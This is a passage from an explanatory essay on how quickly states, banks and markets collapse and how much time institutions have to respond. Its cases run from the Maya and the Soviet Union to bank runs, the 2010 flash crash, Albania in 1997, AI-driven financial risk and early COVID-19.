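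Chichén Itzá, in the north, had natural sinkholes that reached the groundwater. It also collected tribute from much of northern Yucatán and may have traded for maize from central Mexico. Its older district declined during the droughts around 900, but a new one flourished later in the tenth century. The city was also lucky that only three multi-year droughts occurred between 942 and 1022, more than a decade apart. It declined between about 1025 and 1050, during an even more severe dry period. Uxmal, also in the north, had no sinkholes and depended on stored rain, much like the southern cities.

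### What rulers knew and tried

The western Roman court had a usable warning when Carthage fell in 439. It knew what it had lost, and Valentinian's tax law shows that it understood the effect on the army. The best remedy was to retake Africa. In 441 an eastern fleet reached Sicily, but the emperor in Constantinople recalled it to deal with other enemies. In 460 the Vandals captured or destroyed the ships that the western emperor Majorian had assembled in Spain. In 468 a much larger expedition, paid for mainly by the East, reached the African coast, where the Vandals attacked it with fire ships.

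After that defeat, neither court could afford another attempt on the same scale. If 468 was the point of no return, the response window had lasted almost 29 years. The western government had enough time to detect the problem and choose a sensible plan, but it failed to carry the plan out. Majorian also tried to repair the tax system in 458 by cancelling old tax debts and restricting abuses by collectors, but his own general had him killed three years later.

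Britain had far less time to respond. Constantine III left only about two years before the break with Roman officials, and no authority on the island could replace the imperial payroll.

Maya rulers had a harder problem, because they could not tell a run of bad years from the start of something worse. The reservoirs, terraces and channels their predecessors built had helped cities survive dry years for centuries, so kings had good reason to trust them again. Haldon and colleagues point out that these defences also left the population more dependent on resource-intensive systems that needed maintenance. During the long dry period, some communities held more rituals in caves to appease the rain gods. Some researchers think a belief in cyclical time also shaped how people responded, because upheaval was due when a calendar period ended around 889.

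The stalagmite records a single wet year, around 898, between the first two droughts. A farmer at Uxmal who harvested a good crop that year would probably have thought the drought was over, but a longer one began the following year.

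## The Soviet Union, 1985 to 1991

The Soviet Union was a nuclear superpower of fifteen republics and nearly 290 million people. Its economy had been slowing for more than a decade when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and output began to fall in 1990. The state ended on 25 December 1991, 128 days after a failed coup began. Very few specialists had expected the collapse.

### A slowdown in plain sight

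The Soviet state owned nearly all factories, and planners in Moscow told managers what to produce. Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, estimates that output per head grew by 3.5 per cent a year from 1964 to 1973, and by less than 1 per cent a year over the rest of Leonid Brezhnev's rule, which ended in 1982. The country had been catching up with the United States since 1928, but stopped after 1973.

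Official statistics exaggerated growth, partly because planners judged managers by the numbers the managers reported. According to the official series, growth fell from between 6 and 8 per cent a year in the 1960s to 3.5 per cent in the early 1980s. The CIA estimated a fall from nearly 5 per cent to less than 2. Grigorii Khanin, a Soviet critic of the official figures, estimated a fall from about 4 per cent to less than 1. All three sets of figures showed growth slowing. Economists disagreed far more about the size of the economy, and their estimates of Soviet income per head in the late 1980s ranged from 12 to 57 per cent of the American level.

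They also disagreed about how bad the record was. In *The Soviet Economic Decline*, Easterly and Fischer (1994) called Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 the worst in the world after adjusting for investment and workers' education. Beare later found an error in their calculations and reported in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* that correcting it changed the results substantially.

Slow growth alone was a weak warning of collapse, since governments can survive decades of it. Harrison concludes that the economy Brezhnev left behind had serious problems but was not yet hopeless. If he is right, the 1970s look like the start of a build-up to collapse mainly because we know what came later.

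### Reform and empty shops

Gorbachev began with a campaign against alcohol, which reduced both drinking and the government's tax revenue from vodka. In 1986 a fall in the world oil price also reduced export earnings. The budget deficit widened, and the government covered almost all of it by creating money. Because the state fixed most prices, the extra money lengthened queues before it caused much inflation. In *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy* (2002), Harrison reports that shop prices would have had to rise by 19 per cent in 1985, and by 27 per cent in 1988, to bring demand into line with supply.

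A 1987 industrial reform gave managers more freedom, and Gorbachev relaxed censorship and allowed contested elections. In the summer of 1989, coal miners went on strike for better pay and supplies. Gorbachev's government made concessions to the strikers, whom earlier Soviet leaders would have punished.

Harrison thinks this was the decisive moment. In his model, workers make an effort if the state rewards them adequately and they expect punishment for slacking. Punishing workers also harms the state, which keeps secret how much harm it will accept. A reputation for ruthlessness can therefore preserve the system long after its leaders have become unwilling to punish anyone. Once the miners had gone on strike without being punished, workers elsewhere could demand more for the same effort, and the state could not afford to pay them all.

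The timing fits, because output grew through 1989 and began to fall in 1990. But the deficit and the republics' independence movements were also growing in those years, so the timing alone can't show that the strikes were the main cause. Harrison tests one rival explanation, the break-up of trade between the republics. If that had been the main cause, the small republics that depended most on trade should have suffered more than Russia, but he finds very little evidence that they did.

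During 1990 and 1991 money became less and less useful. Farms, factories and republics held back goods instead of delivering them to the state for roubles that bought little. Each had more reason to hoard when others did, just as depositors have more reason to withdraw their savings during a bank run. Many cities rationed basic foods. The Russian republic, led by Boris Yeltsin, kept tax revenue that the central government had counted on. In January 1991 the central government withdrew large banknotes from circulation and gave people three days to exchange a limited amount. It raised shop prices sharply in April, but shops remained short of goods.

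### Plans that ran out of time

Gorbachev had proposals for reform. In the summer of 1990 a team of economists led by Stanislav Shatalin and Grigory Yavlinsky wrote a programme to move to a market economy in 500 days. It would have cut the deficit, sold state property, freed most prices and given the republics much more control. Gorbachev supported it at first, but his prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, opposed it, and in October Gorbachev settled for a vaguer compromise.

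The programme was supposed to run from 1 October 1990 to mid-February 1992, but the Soviet Union ended 450 days after the planned start, before the programme could have been completed. The early steps might have steadied the budget sooner. The programme would also have been unpopular. Surveys cited by Harrison found that most people favoured a market economy in principle but did not want free prices, unemployment or rich people.

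The political response came closer to completion. In a March 1991 referendum, about three-quarters of voters supported preserving the union in a renewed form, although six republics refused to take part officially. Gorbachev then negotiated a treaty that would have moved most powers from Moscow to the republics. The first signing was due on 20 August.

On 19 August, a group that included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB announced a state of emergency. They had confined Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea, and one of their aims was to stop the treaty. He had received imprecise warnings. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had resigned eight months earlier and told parliament that a dictatorship was coming.

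The plotters controlled the army, the police and state television, but they needed officers to obey. Yeltsin denounced them from the Russian parliament building, and crowds gathered to protect it. Some units changed sides, and others avoided carrying out the order to attack. By 21 August the coup had failed.

The failed coup had also discredited the central government, whose own ministers had organised it. Ukraine declared independence on 24 August, and on 1 December more than 90 per cent of its voters confirmed the decision. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed that the union no longer existed. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December.

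Signing the treaty a day or two earlier might have changed this sequence, but it would not have restored the old state. Ukraine had put off its decision until the autumn, and the Baltic republics wanted to leave. The treaty might have preserved a smaller, looser union, but only if the army and the KGB accepted it, and their leaders had just shown that they opposed it.

The union Gorbachev wanted probably became impossible at some point between the failed coup and the Ukrainian vote. If the strikes of July 1989 count as the first reliable warning, he had a little over two years to respond. That estimate is generous, because hardly anyone at the time saw a strike over pay and supplies as a sign that the country might disappear.

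### Why almost nobody foresaw it

The economist Timur Kuran had already proposed an explanation for surprises of this kind in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). He argued that people who dislike their government often pretend to support it while the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification. Because opponents hide their views, neither they nor the government nor foreign intelligence agencies can tell how many of them there are.

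His main example is Iran. In September 1977 a CIA study described the Shah's position as very secure, and sixteen months later he was in exile. Even the Shah's opponents were unprepared. In December 1978, weeks before Ayatollah Khomeini took power, his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April.

Kuran's model gives each person a private opinion, *x*, between 0 (keep the present order) and 1 (replace it). In public, each person must side with the government or the opposition. Two things matter in that choice: the social rewards of belonging to a side, which grow with its support, and the satisfaction of being honest. If people expect a share *S* of society to side with the opposition, a person joins it when

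*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*).

*F* is the reward for supporting the opposition, *f* is the reward for supporting the government, and *N* is the satisfaction of taking a public position close to one's real opinion. When *S* is near zero, the government's rewards can outweigh the satisfaction of honesty even for its strongest opponents. As *S* rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so people with milder objections also join the opposition.

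In one of Kuran's examples, everyone publicly supports the government at first. If people believe that the opposition has 10 per cent support, too few find it worth joining, and its support falls back to zero. If they believe it has slightly more than 20 per cent, enough people join to raise expectations further, and this continues until everyone has changed sides. (The percentages are weighted by influence, so an officer in the capital counts for more than a remote villager.) A minor event that moves expectations from 19 to 21 per cent can therefore bring down a government that looked secure the week before.

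Concessions rarely help once this has begun. The Shah jailed some of his own former ministers and abolished the ministry for women's affairs, but the window for responding had already closed. Kuran doubts that people would have believed him even if he had offered everything the opposition wanted.

The grievances people voice openly after a revolution are less reliable evidence than they look. Historians can use them to explain why the revolution was bound to happen, but former supporters of the old government now have a reason to claim that they always hated it, so they may be falsifying their preferences in the other direction.

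Kuran wrote before the Soviet collapse, and his theory fits it only in part. Censorship and fear certainly hid some opposition, especially in republics such as Lithuania that Stalin had annexed. But Harrison cites considerable evidence of real support for Soviet institutions. Even people who emigrated under Brezhnev, who had less reason than anyone to pretend, still held several basic Soviet values.

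The votes in Ukraine are also hard to explain with Kuran's model, which takes private opinions as given and doesn't account for changes in them. In March 1991 about 70 per cent of Ukrainian voters supported a renewed union, and less than nine months later over 90 per cent chose independence. Both ballots were secret, so fear of punishment can't easily explain the difference. The questions were worded differently, but many people must also have changed their minds after the coup.

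Harrison's account assumes less hidden hatred of the system. People could have been fairly content with it and still asked for more once they learned that the state would not punish them. They had misjudged the government's willingness to use force. This seems the better explanation for the Soviet economy.

### A hundred people in a square

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had described the underlying arithmetic a decade earlier in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99.

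The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but the riot ends with one rioter because everyone else needs to see at least two.

The two crowds are almost identical. Their average thresholds are 49.50 and 49.51, a difference too small for an opinion poll to detect. Yet a newspaper would report a mob of radicals in one square and a lone troublemaker in the other. Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what people want from what a crowd does. A quiet country may be full of people waiting for one more person to act, and a mass uprising may include many who would never have started it.

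In general, the share of people acting in the next period equals the share whose thresholds are at or below the number acting now. This is written *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)], where *F* is the cumulative distribution of thresholds, not Kuran's reward. The sudden jump doesn't require evenly spaced thresholds. Granovetter also considers a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 25. The rule gives a riot of about 4 people if the standard deviation is 12, but everyone riots if it is 13.

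To predict a cascade, a forecaster would need to know, almost exactly, the thresholds of the few people most willing to act. Those people may not know their own thresholds until they have to decide whether to act. A forecaster can still say that a government is vulnerable, because many people dislike it or because soldiers have stopped enforcing its orders, but predicting the month when a cascade will start is much harder. If the cascade is the first reliable warning, the government has only as long to respond as the cascade lasts.

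Real crowds may be somewhat more predictable than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups. In the second square, for example, someone with a threshold of 2 might join after seeing only one rioter, which would restart the chain.

The model may also explain why the August coup failed so quickly. An officer who was the only one to refuse to attack the Russian parliament risked prison or worse. But each refusal made the next one safer, and the plotters could not know in advance how many officers were waiting for someone else to refuse first.

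### Incomes and lives after the state

Government, the economy and daily life deteriorated at very different speeds. The central government lost its remaining authority in four months. The economy had begun to shrink more than a year before the coup, and Harrison finds that real incomes fell by a third in four years. For most of the 1990s, incomes in Russia remained two-fifths below their 1989 peak. The share of Russians living below the official poverty line rose from 2 per cent in the late 1980s to 40 per cent, or nearly 60 million people, by the mid-1990s.

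Male life expectancy in Russia was falling long before the economy was. *Recent Mortality Trend Reversal in Russia* (Timonin, Danilova and colleagues, 2017) reports a drop from 64.4 years in 1965 to 61.7 in 1984. Life expectancy returned to its mid-1960s level during Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign, then fell to 57.4 years in 1994, the lowest on record. It recovered by 3.8 years up to 1998, fell again, and began a lasting rise only after 2003, more than a decade after the Soviet Union dissolved.

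Men of working age were hit hardest. *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region* reports that the premature death rate among Russian men rose 68 per cent, from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate of 4 million extra deaths in Russia from 1990 to 1995.

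Researchers disagree about why so many people died. Alcohol is the best documented cause. Danilova, Shkolnikov and colleagues (2020), in *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017*, used deaths from alcohol poisoning to measure harmful drinking in each year. These were less than 2 per cent of all deaths, too few to change life expectancy much by themselves. Between 1984 and 2003, yearly changes in men's poisoning deaths and life expectancy had a correlation of −0.95, so life expectancy tended to fall when poisoning deaths rose. Each additional poisoning death per 100,000 men was associated with a loss of about 0.13 years of male life expectancy.

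People drank more after the state gave up its controls on alcohol. Vodka became cheap and easy to buy just as people were losing their jobs and savings. *The burden of disease in Russia from 1980 to 2016* links the stress of the transition to heart disease, made worse by drinking. It also notes that life expectancy recovered quickly in the Baltic states, while new crises continued in Russia.

Azarova and colleagues blame rapid privatisation. They compared ten towns where the main employer was privatised quickly with ten similar towns where it was privatised slowly, and asked residents what had happened to their relatives. Between 1992 and 1998, the death rate among working-age men was 13 per cent higher in the fast towns, even after the researchers allowed for drinking and smoking. Given the margin of error, the difference could be as small as 1 per cent or as large as 26 per cent. The 13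 per cent difference is also much smaller than the national rise of 68 per cent, which began before mass privatisation.

The alcohol campaign probably explains part of the timing of the rise in deaths. *The Huge Reduction in Adult Male Mortality in Belarus and Russia* attributes a "mortality wave" to the campaign. Some heavy drinkers who survived the late 1980s because vodka was scarce would have died a few years later even without the collapse. Comparing 1994 with the unusually good years just before it therefore exaggerates the collapse's damage. But male life expectancy in 1994 was still more than four years lower than in 1984, before the campaign began.

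### Kabul, Damascus and Kathmandu

Three governments have since fallen even faster than the Soviet one:

| Country | Start of the fast phase | End of the government | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 6 August 2021: the Taliban take their first provincial capital | 15 August: they enter Kabul | 9 |
| Syria | 27 November 2024: rebels attack in the north-west | 8 December: they take Damascus | 11 |
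| Nepal | 8 September 2025: mass protests begin in Kathmandu | 9 September: the prime minister resigns | 1 |

Armed defeat explains more than hidden opinion does in Afghanistan and Syria. Kuran leaves aside changes of government brought about by long civil wars, and both countries had been at war for more than a decade. Neither the Taliban nor the Syrian rebels had ever hidden their opposition. The balance of force had changed. The United States was withdrawing the troops, air support and contractors that the Afghan army relied on. In Syria, Russia was occupied with its war in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for President Bashar al-Assad.

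The threshold model still helps to explain the speed of these collapses. A garrison that expects nearby garrisons to surrender has little reason to fight on alone, whatever its soldiers think of the enemy. Many Afghan units surrendered through negotiated deals, sometimes with little fighting. Around 11 August 2021, American officials told reporters that Kabul could fall within 90 days, and it fell four days later. Assad tried to stop the same process by ordering a 50 per cent pay rise for career soldiers a week after the Syrian offensive began, but his government fell four days after the order.

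Nepal is closer to Granovetter's crowd, because there was no rebel army. The government blocked most major social media platforms on 4 September, when many young people were already angry about corruption. They had said so publicly for weeks, so there was little hidden opinion to reveal. But nobody knew how many would come out into the streets, or what they would do if the police opened fire. On 8 September the police killed 19 people.

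The government lifted the ban that night. The next day larger crowds set fire to parliament, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. The president and the army stayed in place, and within three days they and representatives of the protesters had agreed that Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, would lead an interim government.

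## Bank runs, market crashes and Albania in 1997

A bank run happens when many depositors withdraw their money at once because they fear the bank will fail. Like the crowd in Granovetter's square, depositors react to what they see others do, so a run can speed up quickly. Banks and exchanges record the time of each transaction, which makes the fast phase of a financial crisis much easier to measure than the fast phase of a government's collapse. Governments have stopped some financial crises within days, mostly where officials already had the legal power to act. Albania's government failed to stop its crisis in 1997, and about 2,000 people died in the violence that followed.

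### A bank with 100 depositors

A bank lends money for years but promises to repay its depositors whenever they ask. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 2000), a reprint of a 1983 article, explains why this promise is useful and why it exposes even a sound bank to panic. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) works through the model with a small example.

One hundred people each deposit $1. The bank puts the $100 into projects that pay $2 for every dollar after two years, but return only the original dollar if the bank ends them after one. Twenty-five depositors will need their money after a year, though nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one year and about $1.81 to anyone who waits two years. Cautious savers prefer this to investing alone, because they get more if they need the money early.

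If only those 25 people withdraw, the bank pays them $32 and leaves $68 invested. That becomes $136 in the second year, or $1.81 for each of the other 75. More generally, if a share *f* of depositors withdraws early, each person who waits gets

2(1 − 1.28*f*) / (1 − *f*).

If half the depositors withdraw early, those who wait get $1.44 each, which is more than the $1.28 they would get by withdrawing early. If 60 per cent withdraw early, those who wait get only $1.16. The tipping point is 56.25 per cent, above which withdrawing early pays more than waiting. If 79 depositors withdraw early, the bank owes them $101.12, which is more than everything it has, and anyone who waits gets nothing.

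A depositor who expects 60 others to withdraw should therefore withdraw too, even if she doesn't need her money and thinks the bank's investments are good. The bank survives if everyone expects calm, because only 25 people withdraw, but it fails if everyone expects a run, because they all do. Diamond points out that even a false newspaper story could start a run, because readers who know it is false may expect other people to believe it.

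The bank could prevent the run by announcing that it will pay only the first 25 people who ask. The others would then know that their $1.81 was safe. But if 30 people really needed money that year, five would have to go without. Deposit insurance avoids this problem, and a government can make the guarantee credible because it can raise taxes to pay for it. Diamond prefers a law passed in advance to a rescue that officials could decide not to provide, since depositors have to believe in the guarantee before they decide whether to run.

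In the model, nothing is wrong with the bank until people panic. But real runs usually start when something makes people doubt the value of a bank's assets, according to the economics blog Money and Banking. Silicon Valley Bank, which lent to technology companies in California, had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, its unrecorded losses were almost as large as its capital. Its depositors had good reason to worry, and the model mainly helps explain why so many of them tried to withdraw their money on the same day.

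### From ten days to one

The economist Jonathan Rose compares the most severe American runs since the Great Depression in the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023). Three of them show how much the speed has varied:

| Bank | Start of the run | Deposits lost | Time taken | Insured share of deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | 7 May 1984 | 30% | 10 days | 15% |
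| Washington Mutual | 8 September 2008 | 10% | 16 days | 74% |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 9 March 2023 | 25% | 1 day | 6% |

Silicon Valley Bank expected to lose another 62 per cent of its deposits on the second day of the run, but regulators closed it first. On average, Continental lost 3 per cent of its deposits a day, Washington Mutual about 0.6 per cent and Silicon Valley Bank 25 per cent.

The 2008 run on Washington Mutual was much slower than the 1984 run on Continental, so runs did not get steadily faster. Deposit insurance explains a good part of the difference. If all the withdrawals had come from uninsured deposits, Continental would have lost roughly 35 per cent of them and Washington Mutual roughly 39 per cent.

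Rose doubts that smartphones explain most of the speed of the 2023 runs. Large companies, which held much of the uninsured money in all these cases, could already order electronic transfers by the late 1970s. During Continental's run, the lobby was calm while employees in the transfer room watched the orders arrive. Rose estimates that newer technology has saved smaller depositors a few hours, or at most a day or two.

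He thinks the more unusual feature of 2023 was that the depositors knew one another. Many of Silicon Valley Bank's customers were start-ups with the same venture capital investors. The investors reportedly advised them to withdraw, and the customers talked to one another by phone and on social media. Signature Bank in New York, which regulators closed the same weekend, lost 20 per cent of its deposits within hours through only 1,600 withdrawals.

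We can't tell from a handful of banks whether the connections between depositors or the technology mattered more, especially as the depositors used their phones to coordinate. If connections matter most, supervisors need to find the banks whose customers would act together, but if technology does, every bank with large uninsured deposits has to prepare for faster withdrawals.

### A holiday, a law and a weekend

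By early 1933 American banks had been failing for more than two years. Michigan's governor closed the banks in his state on 14 February, and the panic spread to other states. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank, many people were withdrawing gold from banks they considered sound because they expected President-elect Franklin Roosevelt to devalue the dollar. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York was running short of gold and urged the government to close every bank.

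Roosevelt had won the election in November but could not take office until 4 March. On 6 March he announced a national bank holiday, relying on a wartime law from 1917 that arguably did not apply. Congress confirmed his authority on 9 March, and the first banks reopened on 13 March. The closure stopped the run, and depositors soon brought back much of their cash. But for a week people could not use their accounts normally. Congress created federal deposit insurance that June.

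During the 2008 financial crisis, the US government had to ask Congress for money. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September, and the Treasury sent Congress a rescue proposal five days later. The bank Washington Mutual failed on 25 September, while Congress was still negotiating. The House of Representatives rejected a version of the proposal on 29 September, and share prices fell almost 9 per cent that day. The president signed a revised law, worth $700 billion, on 3 October. The first payments to banks went out on 28 October, 43 days after Lehman's bankruptcy.

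Officials moved much faster where they already had authority. The Federal Reserve agreed to lend to the insurer AIG one day after Lehman failed. Three days later, the Treasury guaranteed money market funds, using a reserve that Congress had set up in 1934.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the government already had all the main powers it needed to respond. The run began on a Thursday, and regulators closed the bank on Friday. On Sunday evening the government announced that all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank would have access to their money on Monday, including those with more than the $250,000 insurance limit.

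A 1991 law normally requires the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, to deal with a failed bank in the cheapest way. That could have left the uninsured depositors with losses. But the law allows an exception if a failure threatens the wider financial system. Two-thirds of the agency's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury secretary must agree, and the secretary must first consult the president. The agency also had a fund, paid for by banks, to cover the cost. The Federal Reserve used an emergency power dating from 1932 to lend to other banks against their bonds at face value.

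Existing law specified who had to agree and where the money would come from, so nobody had to draft a bill or persuade Congress to vote, which had taken 13 days in 2008. Officials still had to judge how dangerous the situation was. The Federal Reserve's main payment system was closed from Friday evening until Sunday night, so depositors at other banks could not easily move large sums while officials deliberated.

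These powers did not save Silicon Valley Bank. On Thursday its uninsured customers could not know that the government would protect them on Sunday, so they still had good reason to withdraw their money. The announcement did not calm everyone either. First Republic, another Californian bank, lost about 14 per cent of its deposits on the Friday before it and 23 per cent on the Monday after, and failed on 1 May. The weekend decision probably prevented many more runs, though that is hard to prove.

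### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices crashed and mostly recovered in about 36 minutes. According to the official investigation, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), investors were worried about Greece's debts before the crash, and the main indices were already down more than 4 per cent for the day.

At 2:32 p.m. an investment company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a bet on the future level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's software was set to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

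High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. That raised the trading volume, so the software sold faster. The price fell 3 per cent between 2:41 and 2:44, and soon afterwards traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in about 14 seconds, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* in the trade publication FOW. By 2:45:28, less than 1 per cent of the morning's buy orders remained.

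At that second the exchange's computers halted trading in E-minis for five seconds to stop a chain of automatic sales from pushing the price below a preset limit. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Some buyers returned, and when trading resumed at 2:45:33 prices steadied and soon began to rise. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) measured a fall of 5.1 per cent in the first 13 minutes and a rise of 6.4 per cent in the next 23.

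Judging by the timing, the pause probably caused the recovery, though one crash isn't enough to prove it. The original selling program ran until 2:51, after prices had started to rise, so its ending can't explain the recovery. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, and they recommend wider use of short pauses.

The halt covered only one market, and the worst of the crash in individual shares came after it. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from the securities' starting prices. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. A committee advising the regulators thought the halt had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after important news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

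Regulators took 147 days, until 30 September, to publish their account of what had happened. The exchange could stop the fall without that account because it had decided in advance what kind of price movement should trigger a halt. A pause was also enough because the companies were no weaker than they had been at lunchtime. A pause would have done little for a bank holding bonds that had really lost their value.

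### Albania, November 1996 to April 1997

Albania was the poorest country in Europe when communism ended there. Its state banks were so slow that a payment between two of them could take more than 15 days. Many people instead lent their savings to private companies that promised very high interest. These companies either started as pyramid schemes, which pay earlier investors with money from later ones, or became them (Jarvis 2000, *The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania*).

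A scheme of this kind needs ever larger deposits. VEFA, the largest company, offered 8 per cent a month, a rate that doubles a debt in nine months if investors leave their interest in the scheme. By November 1996 a rival called Xhafferi was promising to triple people's money in three months, a doubling time of less than two months. Farmers sold their livestock to invest, and others sold their homes. Two schemes alone attracted over a million depositors in a country of about three and a half million people. In total, the schemes owed $1.2 billion, almost half of the country's annual output.

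The central bank's governor had been calling for an investigation since September 1995, fourteen months before the first default. The chief prosecutor said the banking law did not apply to the companies, several of which helped fund the ruling party's election campaign. The International Monetary Fund strongly warned the president in August 1996, and the finance minister first warned the public in October. In November the government set up a committee to investigate, but it never met. Jarvis suspects that the warnings from abroad came too late to do much good. The schemes had taken in much of their money during 1996, so closing them in 1995 would have hurt far fewer people.

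A scheme called Sude defaulted on 19 November, and people stopped depositing money in the others. In January 1997 Sude and the much larger Gjallica declared bankruptcy, which set off riots, especially in the southern city of Vlorë. The government froze the bank accounts of two schemes, which held about $250 million, and later returned this money to depositors. It left the largest companies alone, and VEFA kept advertising on television during the worst of the violence.

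The government resigned on 8 March, after most of the army and police had deserted. By mid-March, about sixteen weeks after the first default, crowds were looting armouries. They took almost a million weapons. An international force led by Italy arrived in April and helped restore order in the capital and the north, but the government still did not control large parts of the country that month.

The economy recovered quickly. Output fell by 7 per cent in 1997 and grew by 8 per cent in 1998. Jarvis finds that the direct economic effects of the schemes were limited, and that much of the damage came from the disorder.

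### Why 2008 and 2023 ended differently

The size of the losses doesn't explain why public order collapsed in Albania but not in richer countries. Iceland's three largest banks, whose combined assets were several times the country's GDP, failed within a week in October 2008. Large protests helped bring down the government the following January, but the police stayed in control and there was no looting of armouries as there had been in Albania.

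One difference is that savers in Albania lost their money. Most of Washington Mutual's deposits were insured, and the bank's buyer took over the rest. In 2023 the US government protected all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, and Iceland guaranteed deposits held at home. Many people lost jobs and houses after 2008, but over months or years. Albanians' savings vanished within weeks, and their government refused to compensate anyone from its budget. That decision gave people little reason to wait quietly, though it did help to stabilise the economy later, and Jarvis calls it courageous.

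Albanians also had more reason to blame the state. Many believed that the government had rigged the May 1996 election. Its ministers had appeared at the companies' parties, and the prime minister accepted a medal from VEFA in the same month that Sude defaulted. When the riots began, soldiers and police were unwilling to defend such a government, and anyone could take the weapons. American and Icelandic institutions also lost public trust in 2008, but both countries kept paying their police, and opponents of each government could expect to replace it in a fair election.

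These explanations overlap, and too few countries are involved to tell how much each one mattered. The explanations do suggest that a fast financial collapse is most dangerous where the state is already weak. Deposit insurance does little to delay a bank run if depositors don't believe the government will pay.

### If machines decide when to run

An AI system that manages money for a bank or investment fund would face the same choice as a depositor in Diamond's example, but could decide in seconds. It would gain by keeping the money in place if others did the same, and by withdrawing first if others were about to withdraw. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) use a game-theoretic model in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* to argue that AI would make existing weaknesses, such as debt and shortages of cash, more dangerous. Systems that learn from the same data may reach the same conclusion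 at the same time, and each has more reason to sell quickly if it expects the others to. In VoxEU's *AI financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann say that stress that once unfolded over days or weeks could now unfold in minutes or hours.

A model can show that this is possible, but not how likely it is. The closest precedent is the flash crash, which involved fairly simple programs that traded by fixed rules. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in April 2026 that the financial system was not yet using advanced AI in a way that posed systemic risk, though it expected the risk to grow, "potentially rapidly". CNA's commentary *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* quotes this judgement and warns that regulators may be watching the wrong people. The hydrologist who wrote it had never traded, but he built an automated trading platform with an AI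 coding tool in less than a week. He worries about thousands of amateurs doing this with the same few models.

If a run on several banks took an hour, the procedure of March 2023 would be too slow, because two boards and the Treasury secretary could hardly meet in time. The response would have to be at least partly automatic. Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June that the Bank is studying circuit breakers and "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a whole market, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. An unnecessary five-second trading halt does little harm, but closing banks by mistake could leave people without wages or food money, and might start the panic it was supposed to prevent.

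AI could also give supervisors more time. Danielsson and Uthemann think it might stabilise the financial system, depending on the goals people give it and on how severe the shock is. They want the authorities to build their own AI systems and expertise. A supervisor's system could look for banks whose depositors have the same investors, or test in advance how trading programs would react to a shock. It could then recommend a response while the first withdrawals were still coming in. This would help most where officials lack information but would be free to act on it. The governor of Albania's central bank already knew enough in 1995 to call for the schemes to be closed, but the prosecutor and ministers who could have helped him did not want to act.

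## COVID-19 in the first months of 2020

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease that appeared in the Chinese city of Wuhan in late 2019 and reached most of the world within about three months. It spread more slowly than a bank run but much faster than governments normally work. In March 2020, the number of intensive-care patients in Britain was doubling every three to five days. This is probably the best-documented recent case of institutions facing a fast-growing crisis, because many countries published daily figures and a British public inquiry later questioned 166 witnesses about government decisions.

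### From the first alert to the first restrictions

On 31 December 2019 the World Health Organization learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan. China already had a network for reporting outbreaks, but Swaine (2020), in *Chinese Crisis Decision Making*, finds that officials did not use it early enough. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* describes gaps in what China told other countries and attempts to discipline people who spoke publicly about the outbreak. On 20 January China confirmed that the virus passed from person to person, and three days later it closed off Wuhan.

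Other governments had roughly the same public information, but acted at very different times:

| Country | First confirmed case | First national restrictions on daily life | Days after 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 21 January | 2 February: the government extends the school holidays | 33 |
| South Korea | 20 January | 23 February: the government postpones the school term | 54 |
| Italy | 30 January | 4 March: the government closes all schools | 64 |
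| United Kingdom | 31 January | 16 March: the government advises people to avoid social contact | 76 |

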